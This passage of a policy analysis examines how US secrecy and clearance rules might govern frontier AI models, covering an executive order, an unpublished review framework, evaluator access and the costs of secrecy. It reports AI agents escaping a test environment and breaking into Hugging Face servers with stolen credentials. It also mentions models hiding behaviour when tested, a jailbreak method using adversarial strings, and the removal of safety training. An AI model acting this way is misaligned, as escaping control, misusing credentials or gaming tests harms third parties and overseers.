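An official can also downgrade a secret, lowering its level so that more people may see it, or declassify it altogether. The official who classified the information can do this, and so can a successor, a supervisor or someone the agency has appointed for the purpose. The company can't, even if its own engineers discovered the information. An official who can't name an earlier date or event for declassification normally sets it for ten years after classification, but can set it as late as 25 years after. Even once information is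 declassified, a contract or an export rule may still forbid publishing it.

Classified information stays classified after it leaks. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office told agencies that the cables were still classified, and that staff without clearances should not read them. If the same rule applied to a stolen AI model, American researchers might be forbidden to study it even if anyone abroad could download it.

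### What a classification guide for a model would cover

If Congress passed a statute that let an agency restrict dangerous models regardless of who trained them, the agency would need a guide covering what AI companies publish, share or release.

| What might leave | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Restricted, along with modified copies that keep the dangerous ability | Someone has to test each modified copy |
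| Training methods | Open, except for the steps that produced the dangerous ability | Other companies may already know those steps |
| Test results | Overall result open, successful attacks restricted | Even the overall result tells rivals what is possible |
| Safety findings | Shared quickly with other developers and published after a fix | The same finding may help someone defeat the safeguards |
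| Answers to users | Filtered automatically | There are far too many for people to review |

The ordinary marking rules would work badly for model weights. A test report that restates a Secret frequency is itself Secret, and by the same logic any model derived from secret weights would be secret too. The rules would rightly cover a compressed copy, but they might also cover a tiny model that learned nothing from the large one except how to summarise emails. A classification guide for models would have to release a derived model from these controls once tests found no dangerous abilities, and the agency would need enough testers to keep up with the modified versions that developers constantly produce.

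Training methods are easier to deal with, because companies already keep the most valuable ones as trade secrets. The rule would mainly affect researchers who want to publish, and it would raise the strongest First Amendment objections.

Safety findings need the most permissive rule. If the example developer finds a way to detect when a model is hiding its intentions, every other developer should have the method, including foreign ones. The government has occasionally disclosed safety secrets for this reason. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. But a new way to switch off a model's safeguards should be handled like a software flaw, which a company reports privately and publishes once customers have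 the fix.

Nobody could review answers to users the way an official reviews a conference talk. Suppose the example developer's service gives five million answers a day. A person who spent two minutes on each would get through 240 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need almost 21,000 reviewers, about five times its staff of 4,000. It would have to use an automatic filter instead. If one answer in 100,000 would contain restricted information, there would be 50 a day, and a filter that caught 99 percent of them would miss one every two days. It would probably miss more in practice, because attackers can keep rewording a question until it gets through. If the filter also blocked one harmless answer in a thousand, about 5,000 legitimate requests would fail each day.

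An agency would therefore have to decide what failure rate it could accept. The classification system offers no guidance on that decision, because it doesn't allow contractors to give away any secrets.

### When the example developer's model passes the threshold

Suppose the imaginary statute also sets a threshold for hacking ability, and tests show that the example developer's new model exceeds it. The agency lets the company keep the model and continue its research but forbids it to release the weights.

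#### Use inside the company

The 80 people who can already copy the weights would keep that access if they passed the required vetting, and the other 720 could still query the model through restricted tools. The need-to-know rule would narrow access further. An engineer repairing the safeguards has a good reason to use the model's full hacking abilities, but one who wants help with a spreadsheet can use an older model.

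Using an AI model internally can be dangerous even if everyone involved is trustworthy. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information for a task. This happened during an internal evaluation, so a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented it.

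Similarly, keeping a missile secret doesn't entitle an arms maker to test it wherever it likes. Permission to develop a dangerous model would need its own conditions, such as an isolated network, limits on what agents may do, and a duty to report escapes.

#### Selling a weakened version

The government has let the public use a weakened version of a military technology before. Until May 2000, it deliberately degraded the civilian signal from its GPS satellites, so ordinary receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres, while military ones were much more accurate. President Clinton then ended this, and civilian accuracy immediately improved roughly tenfold.

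The example developer could weaken its model in two ways. It could put filters around the original weights and sell access over the internet, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This is cheap, but a customer who bypasses the filters gets the model's full abilities. Or it could train a new model without the material from which the first one learned to hack. This protects better against a bypass but is expensive, and the new model might be worse at ordinary programming, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge as fixing it.

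Either version could go on sale fairly soon if it passed the tests, because the company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. The agency could approve it provisionally, test the exact version customers would use, and repeat the tests after major updates.

#### Publishing the weights

Publication needs a much stricter test because nobody can reverse it, and because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit group, removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The agency would therefore have to assess what a determined attacker could make the model do, as well as how it behaves when published.

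OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. But attackers keep improving their methods after publication, so developers should probably delay releasing a model that barely passes.

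The original weights would fail such a test as long as the model's hacking ability remained dangerous. They might become safe to publish once defenders had better tools than the model gave attackers, or once comparable models were freely available. Even if comparable models were available, though, publishing the weights could still give attackers something they didn't have, for instance if the model ran on cheaper hardware.

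#### Lifting the restriction

Under the ordinary rules, only the government could lift the restriction, and its first review could be ten years away, which is far too long for an AI model. A statute could instead make the restriction expire after six months unless an official renewed it based on new tests. The company would need the right to submit its own evidence and to appeal to someone other than the official who imposed the restriction.

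The rules for private imaging satellites offer another approach. An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate one, and the department can limit how sharp its images are. Since 2020, a satellite whose images are no better than those available from foreign sources without an American licence has faced the lightest conditions, and only a satellite with new abilities can face special temporary limits. The same principle would stop the government from holding back an American model long after a foreign company had published an equally capable one, but officials would have to admit that the foreign model was as good.

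### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The threshold is also classified, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

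The order also provides for a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". Those partners may receive the model before it goes on public sale. If the example developer planned to give its model to a few banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access would begin no earlier than 30 January. The developer and the government would choose the banks together.

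The order does not let the NSA block a model's release. Under Section 3, it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so the example developer could fail every test and still publish its weights the next day. The order's benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so the order might not cover a model that is dangerous because it could help design a pathogen. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much administrative machinery it creates.

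#### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to write the framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order does not classify the framework, but the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

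The next day, officials presented the framework to invited companies. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September article on incident reporting. Firms outside the meeting knew even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that they won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

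Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Employees would have limited access, though Axios did not specify whose employees. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

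That timing makes the framework almost the opposite of industrial security, which controls a project from its first secret document. A reviewer who first sees a nearly finished model can advise on its release but cannot influence how the company trained it or what its agents did in the months before. According to the September article, the framework also has no process for reporting incidents to the public, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier.

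The framework also excludes open models and explicitly doesn't restrict them after release. A developer that intended to publish its weights could therefore argue that its model was not covered, although publication is the only kind of release that can't be undone. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Even then it would not affect Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", which matter little to a Chinese lab.

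There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen, and the test tasks might teach attackers something. But these reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can object. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted a similar distinction in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked for the framework to be published but allowed that officials might need to withhold some portions. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered.

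#### Whether it is licensing in fact

Adam Conner had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the framework was voluntary in name only. He relies mostly on the sequence of events in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

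Conner also worries about favouritism and gives two hypothetical examples. Under secret rules, a president could give early access to one party's organisation and not the other's, or hold back a model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. Critics on the right share some of Conner's concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

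The administration answers that companies choose to take part and that the order disclaims licensing. Legally, this is stronger than Conner allows when he calls the June export controls a stark contradiction of the order. The disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorises, and another section leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could use export law without breaching the order. But whatever the legal basis, the example developer would know after June that officials could close its service within hours, and would probably do what they asked.

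Five Democratic senators raised this problem in a letter dated 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but objected to standards that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked which officials decide, under what legal authority, how a company can present evidence and appeal, and what would lead the government to lift a restriction. They also asked what law allows officials to request changes to a model informally while raising the possibility of export controls, and how officials record such requests. The senators gave the administration 30 days to reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

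The senators also argued that some customers will choose Chinese models if they can't predict whether an American one will still be available next month. They pointed out that during the OpenAI break-in, the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

The government may have a larger role than these episodes suggest. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA scrutinises and occasionally slows unreleased models more than the public knows. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He named no models or sources for this, and some could be cases already public, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If there were others, officials have been using a veto that the order does not give them.

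A formal licensing law would give the example developer more protection than this arrangement does, even though VandeHei judged the government's approach favourably and the NSA has unusual technical skill. Under such a law, the company could read the standard, demand a written decision and challenge that decision in court. The order expressly creates no rights that a company can enforce, and a developer that has agreed to a request over the phone may have no decision to appeal.

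### Who could check secret work

#### Independent evaluators

The NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise and access to catch errors. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, with cleared officials still making the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they depend on funding from the Defense Department and other agencies, so they might be better at finding technical mistakes than at telling the NSA its policy was wrong. They also couldn't tell the public what they found.

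Much of what the public knows about recent AI incidents came from outsiders without clearances. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The Office of Representative Casar's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* (2026) relies on public disclosures by both companies and on press reports. It also describes two unsanctioned actions by OpenAI-powered agents that the UK's AI Security Institute revealed, and another incident that Irregular, a private testing firm, identified.

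If the models had been classified, METR would have needed a facility clearance, a sponsor and a staff of US citizens before it could begin. It could have published only what a government reviewer approved. The British institute would have needed American permission even to receive the information.

Like classification, a private company can limit what evaluators see. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the incident's independent audit, which involved METR and Redwood. A regulator could improve on both arrangements by giving named evaluators a legal right of access and letting them publish their conclusions without dangerous details.

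#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but gave no further details. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI set out its position in an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

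The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. According to the Associated Press report, Korbak was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as part of his work. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them for a project with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

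The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have facts about particular disclosures that it can't discuss without revealing more, and a company needs to control who shares its secrets. But OpenAI called its policies clear, while the three said their conduct was normal under the working practices of the time. Both accounts could be true if the written policy was strict and managers had been ignoring it.

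A formal classification system might have prevented some of this confusion. Korbak and colleagues complain that the rules are unclear and warn that employees are now guessing where the line is. Under a classification system, each document would have carried a marking, a guide would have explained the reasons, and Korbak could have asked an official in writing whether METR was allowed to see a particular result. But a cleared employee who shares the wrong file risks prosecution as well as dismissal, so a cautious researcher might stop talking to evaluators altogether. If the dispute had involved secrets, the three might also have needed the government's permission to publish their letter.

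#### Whistleblowers with clearances

A defence contractor's employee who reports lawbreaking, gross waste or a serious danger to public safety has some legal protection. The report must concern the government contract and go to an approved recipient, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the inspector general and may get the job back. Since 2018, a separate law has covered contractors who work for intelligence agencies. Neither law protects someone who gives classified information to a journalist or to an uncleared evaluator like METR.

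These laws would not protect the example developer's staff, because the company has no government contract. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, would protect staff responsible for managing the gravest safety risks if they reported a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It would not cover reports to an outside evaluator. If the model were classified, the state attorney general might not be allowed to receive the details.

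A whistleblower can also lose a security clearance without being fired, which has much the same effect if the job requires one. Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts rarely question a decision to revoke a clearance. Any law that made frontier models secret would therefore need to protect whistleblowers' clearances as well as their jobs, and to name cleared people outside the company who could hear safety concerns.

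#### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress don't need clearances, but in practice agencies decide how much to tell them and who else may attend briefings. For the most tightly held special access programs, the Defense Department can limit its reports to eight senior members of the defence committees. A member who learns something troubling often can't explain it to voters. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how officials had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He couldn't describe the interpretation, and the public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked an order for the bulk collection of phone records.

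Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI, wants to avoid this by giving the job to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The agency could still send its most sensitive tests to the NSA, and Congress could debate most of the agency's decisions in public.

Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they usually defer to officials about the harm that disclosure would do. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers killed when an Air Force bomber crashed asked for the accident report. The government refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details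 of the secret equipment.

The order that governs classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But as *Reynolds* showed, that rule is hard to enforce when the court doesn't read the document. If a classified AI model broke into another company's network, the victim might have the same difficulty proving that the developer had been careless.

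## What secrecy costs in money, talent and later invention

Nobody knows what official secrecy costs the United States. The government's last published overall estimate, for fiscal 2017, counted only what agencies and contractors spent on security. It left out the researchers who couldn't take part in secret work and the inventions that nobody built on. For a company like the example developer, those losses could easily exceed the security budget.

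### What government and industry spend

ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* estimates that the government spent $18.39 billion to protect classified information in fiscal 2017, 9 percent more than the year before. Contractors spent another $1.49 billion. The government's largest costs were $6.59 billion for computer systems and $5.45 billion for managing and overseeing security. Agencies spent only $103 million on declassification, about 0.6 percent of the total. ISOO warned that spending so little on declassification saves little in the long run, because records that stay classified still need guards and secure computers.

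These numbers are less precise than they look. ISOO could not audit the agencies' figures, and agencies had trouble separating the cost of protecting secrets from the ordinary cost of guarding a building or running a network. Long-term comparisons are misleading because ISOO left the intelligence agencies out of its older totals. Those agencies accounted for $2.38 billion of the $16.89 billion that ClearanceJobs reported for fiscal 2016.

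The industry figure came from a survey by the Defense Security Service (DSS), one of the bodies that became DCSA. DSS asked companies mainly about the cost of their security staff, because other costs were hard to define. Each facility security officer also estimated what share of the site's security costs went on staff, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). If an officer reported $300,000 for staff and thought this was 60 percent of the total, the estimate for the site would be $500,000. The $1.49 billion total works out to about $119,000 for each of today's 12,500 cleared sites. But the survey counted only people whose jobs exist to carry out security requirements, so it left out other costs, such as paying an engineer who spends six months waiting for a clearance.

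The next annual report, ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*, left out the totals. ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, wrote in it that he had analysed the agencies' data and concluded that ISOO needed more uniform and accurate ways of collecting it. He expected the reform to take several years. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out that the report had shrunk from 69 pages to 12. DSS's successor planned to continue the contractor survey in 2020, so officials may have newer, unpublished industry figures.

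The newest official figure covers only clearance investigations, on which agencies reported spending $983 million in fiscal 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). They had reported $1.5 billion for 2021, $714 million for 2022 and about $300 million for 2023. ISOO can't tell whether spending changed this much or agencies counted it differently. Because a single item could contain errors this large, the 2017 total is best read as a rough indication of scale.

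#### What cleared staff earn

Cleared workers earned an average of $126,125 in 2025, up 6 percent from the year before, according to the survey in ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026). People with a Secret clearance from the Defense Department averaged $107,439, and those with a Top Secret clearance averaged $126,839. Those with a Top Secret clearance and access to intelligence material averaged $139,261.

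It is hard to say how much of this is due to the clearance itself. About 38 percent of the respondents work in or near Washington, where cleared staff earn roughly $20,000 more than elsewhere. Half of the respondents are senior staff with at least ten years' experience. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth*, an article on a job board, notes that federal wage data don't isolate a clearance premium. Jones, in *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, puts the mid-career premium for a Top Secret clearance with intelligence access at $30,000 to $45,000, but takes the figure from an earlier edition of the ClearanceJobs survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

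If the example developer paid the top of that range to everyone in its 800 sensitive posts, it would spend an extra $36 million a year. A company that buys $1.5 billion of chips could afford that. Finding enough people eligible for a clearance would be harder.

### Who could do the work

As of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers had been born or educated abroad, according to a Just Security article citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The article doesn't explain how CSET chose the leading researchers. The category is also much broader than the group that the citizenship rule excludes, because it includes American citizens born abroad and could include people born in the US who took a degree abroad.

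MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, tracked the origins of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, using the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. Just Security reports from this tracker that 38 percent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences had first degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. This seems to combine two different results. In the tracker's edition on NeurIPS 2022, the Chinese-educated share rose from 27 percent in 2019 to 38 percent among researchers at American institutions, and from 29 to 47 percent among researchers worldwide.

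Most of those who came to the United States seem to have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. Some have probably become citizens since. A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, but people born in China or India may wait many years for permanent residence because the United States limits each country's share.

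None of these sources gives the share of people with access to unreleased weights who are US citizens, which is the most important number here. If 70 percent of the example developer's 800 staff with access, or 560 people, had been born or educated abroad, the rule would exclude 280 of them (35 percent of the team) if half were citizens and all 560 if none were.

A researcher who loses access may also take their knowledge to a competitor. China recruits foreign researchers, including people with no previous ties to the country, through programmes such as Qiming. According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, before the June 2026 executive order US officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but companies objected and the order did not include the ban.

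#### Whether researchers would refuse

Some eligible researchers might not want to do secret work. In 1943 the physicist Edward Condon resigned as associate director of Los Alamos after about six weeks, largely because security rules stopped scientists from talking freely to colleagues elsewhere in the bomb project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen reportedly resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

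But most of Condon's colleagues stayed, and Google's protesters objected mainly to helping with drone strikes. When CSET surveyed 160 American AI professionals in 2019 and 2020, only about a quarter had a negative view of working on Pentagon projects. The survey was small and did not measure views on secrecy separately.

There seems to be no good estimate of how many AI researchers would leave if the model they work on became classified. Frontier developers already require confidentiality, so people who insist on publishing everything have probably gone elsewhere. A clearance would add government checks on researchers' private lives, a duty to report foreign contacts and the threat of prison for disclosing classified information. People with family abroad might reasonably object to these even if they were happy to keep a company's secrets.

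### The example developer's bill

The cost of clearing the 800 posts depends on several assumptions:

- Congress requires a clearance for every post, and the company already has its facility clearance.
- The company submits all its applications on the same day. DCSA takes the current average of 197 days for Secret or 243 for Top Secret, grants no interim clearances and approves every citizen.
- Each post costs $400,000 a year in pay and benefits, and an employee does nothing useful while waiting. (This is within the range that AI companies pay counterintelligence staff, so it is a plausible figure for researchers.)
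- No non-citizen gets a limited access authorization. The company moves the non-citizens to other useful work and immediately hires a citizen for each of their posts, at a cost of $200,000 for recruitment and training. The new employee then waits as long as everyone else.

Under these assumptions, the total is 800 × $400,000 × *d*/365 + *b* × $200,000, where *d* is the wait in days and *b* is the number of posts held by non-citizens.

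| Non-citizens | Posts barred by citizenship | Citizens idle while waiting | Idle pay for existing citizens (Secret) | Hiring replacements and paying them to wait (Secret) | Total (Secret) | Total (Top Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 240 | 560 | $121 million | $100 million | $221 million | $261 million |
| 50 percent | 400 | 400 | $86 million | $166 million | $253 million | $293 million |
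| 70 percent | 560 | 240 | $52 million | $233 million | $285 million | $325 million |

The figures are rounded. The Secret total rises by only 29 percent from the top row to the bottom, because every post has to wait for a clearance, whoever fills it. That increase probably understates the cost of the citizenship rule, since a company can't reliably replace the person who designed its training method for $200,000 and might not find 560 qualified citizens at any price.

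Waiting for clearances accounts for most of the cost, and the government could reduce it. If DCSA granted everyone an interim clearance after 30 days, the Secret-level cost of waiting would fall from $173 million to $26 million. If Congress instead required clearances only for the 80 people who can copy the weights, every total in the table would fall by 90%, assuming the same mix of citizens and non-citizens. The company could also hire people who already have clearances. Avoiding a 243-day wait would save about $266,000 per person, several times the usual pay premium for cleared workers.

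The cost would be much higher if staff had to stop work while the company sought its own clearance. That takes from February to October 2027 in the timetable worked out earlier, and idle pay would add $212 million. The table also leaves out idle chips, at about $1 million a day, and the value of being first. The 2026 pause in code-breaking research reportedly set Anthropic back nearly two months, and a developer that stopped for six or seven months could lose its lead.

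### Inventions that nobody built on

The best evidence on how secrecy affects later invention comes from the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the war. They applied to roughly one patent application in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The orders covered radar and cryptography, but also commercial products such as synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal. National Cash Register risked losing British patent rights because an order stopped it from pursuing its application there.

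The office lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so an inventor who applied in 1940 might have had to stay silent for five years, while one who applied in 1945 waited only a few months. Officials had picked out important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross therefore compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and checked whether those with longer waits did worse.

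For companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, relative to similar patents. The difference came mainly from inventions that followed three or four years after the original application, and then it faded. Gross concludes that secrecy led to the loss of a generation of follow-up inventions, but that inventors didn't permanently forget the ideas.

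Gross also examined whether companies returned to the fields in which they had received orders. In simplified form, the calculation was

*P* = *β* × *s* + company effect + period effect,

where *P* is the chance that a company filed at least one patent in a field during a five-year period, and *s* is the share of its wartime applications in that field that the office made secret. For 1946 to 1950, *β* was −0.27. A company with half its applications under secrecy orders was therefore about 11 percentage points less likely to patent in the field than a company with a tenth of them. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the same difference in secrecy meant a drop of 27 points. There was no clear effect on large companies or on government research contractors.

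Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in a catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

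The orders seem to have kept information out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books once the orders ended in 1945. But this doesn't show that foreign governments lacked the information. In late 1944, Julius Rosenberg gave the Soviet Union a working proximity fuse, one of the most closely guarded American weapons technologies, and a search of patents and books would not detect that kind of leak.

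The study has other limits. A company that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, although Gross thinks the larger effect on small companies is evidence that research did fall. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so the data miss some early follow-up work. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the damage to American invention as a whole may have been modest.

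A frontier developer could lose the chance to sell its model, as the companies in Gross's study lost the chance to sell their inventions. It wouldn't lose patent rights in its weights, because it doesn't patent them. Like the companies that suffered most, the example developer has no government customer. A large developer with Pentagon contracts could probably absorb the cost, and might benefit if secrecy kept smaller rivals out.

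### Three official arguments for less secrecy

Three groups of experts advising the government had argued, long before Gross's study, that secrecy was doing more harm than officials realised.

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that technical secrets were unlikely to last five years and might last only one. It thought the government could cut classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent. It argued that American microwave electronics and computing had advanced faster after officials released wartime research in 1946, and doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. It also reported that secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists. Its members included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who had experience of secret work and supported weapons research.

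The task force relied on its members' judgement and had no comparison group. Some secrets, such as IBM's method of attacking ciphers, have lasted much longer than it expected. New commercial demand might also explain why microwave electronics and computing boomed after 1946.

The National Academy of Sciences looked at universities in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the work of a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The Reagan administration was worried that Soviet scientists were learning too much from American campuses. The Corson panel found that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage, and argued that the country was safer staying ahead through open research than trying to hide its results. It would allow restrictions on university research only if the technology met four conditions:

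- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and its application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other friendly country that has it protects it equally well.

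If China replaces the Soviet Union, frontier AI plausibly meets every condition except the last, because Chinese companies train strong models themselves. An American finding, such as a particular training method, could still pass the test if Chinese developers had not discovered it. The Corson conditions therefore work better for individual findings than for a whole field.

The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, reported in 1997 that secrecy is a form of regulation that controls what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Citizens can read and contest an ordinary regulation, but they may never learn that a secret exists. An official who classifies too much suffers none of the consequences, while one who classifies too little may face serious trouble. The commission wanted a statute to govern classification, and argued that officials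 would protect important secrets better if they kept fewer secrets overall.

Moynihan also argued that secrecy misleads the government itself. Starting in the 1940s, Army codebreakers read Soviet messages that identified spies in the United States, but President Truman apparently never learned of the project, though historians still dispute how much he knew.

### The historians' reply

The historian Peter Westwick argues in *Secret Science* (2000) that science can still work properly in secret. The national laboratories recreated much of ordinary scientific life for people with clearances by holding classified conferences, circulating reports and publishing classified journals. Scientists could therefore build a reputation and have colleagues check their work. In 1952 the government also set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, which competed with Los Alamos and reviewed its designs.

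A dispute in the 1980s shows the strength and the weakness of this system. Livermore was developing an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down missiles. Physicists with clearances realised that the instruments measuring the laser might be producing a false signal, as good reviewers would have in open science. But Teller had already sent senior officials very optimistic letters about the project. When Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, wanted to send corrections, the lab's director stopped him. Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985, and the public learned of the dispute two years later.

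Westwick's argument depends on the community being large enough. The national laboratories employed thousands of scientists at several sites, and the government paid for their conferences and journals. If the example developer were the only company with a dangerous model, its 400 cleared citizens would mostly check one another's work.

### Developers that already publish little

Some frontier developers already withhold research, so a law that made training methods secret would take less from other researchers now than it would have in 2017, when Google published the design on which most language models are based. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

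But ideas still spread when people change jobs. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and researchers often move between the leading companies. They can't lawfully take files or trade secrets, but they do take experience of what works. If that experience included classified facts, they would have to keep those facts from uncleared colleagues until they were declassified, even at another American company. Classification could therefore slow the field considerably even if companies published as many papers as before.

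Government secrecy could also improve some communication between companies. Rival developers withhold information from each other for commercial reasons, and a classified conference might let their staff compare notes on a dangerous capability without making it public. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar without clearances in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A similar programme for unreleased models would give developers some of the outside checking that Los Alamos and Livermore gave each other.

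Secrecy could hurt safety research more than research on making models stronger, because much of the safety research happens outside the companies. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used models with published weights to find strings of text that defeated safety training. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. The researchers needed the weights to calculate which strings to try, so they could not have developed the attack this way if every capable model had been secret. Attackers could use the same method, but the companies learned of a weakness that their own testing had not fixed.

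If secrecy covered only the most dangerous models, outsiders could continue this work on weaker ones, but some of their findings might not carry over. A flaw in a common training method probably affects models of many sizes. But a model might learn to recognise tests and hide its behaviour only once it became very capable, and outsiders could then study the problem only if they had access to the restricted model. If the example developer had 60 safety researchers and half were foreign citizens, the citizenship rule would also exclude 30 of the people best placed to find the problem.

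## Choosing between clearances, private vetting and civilian rules

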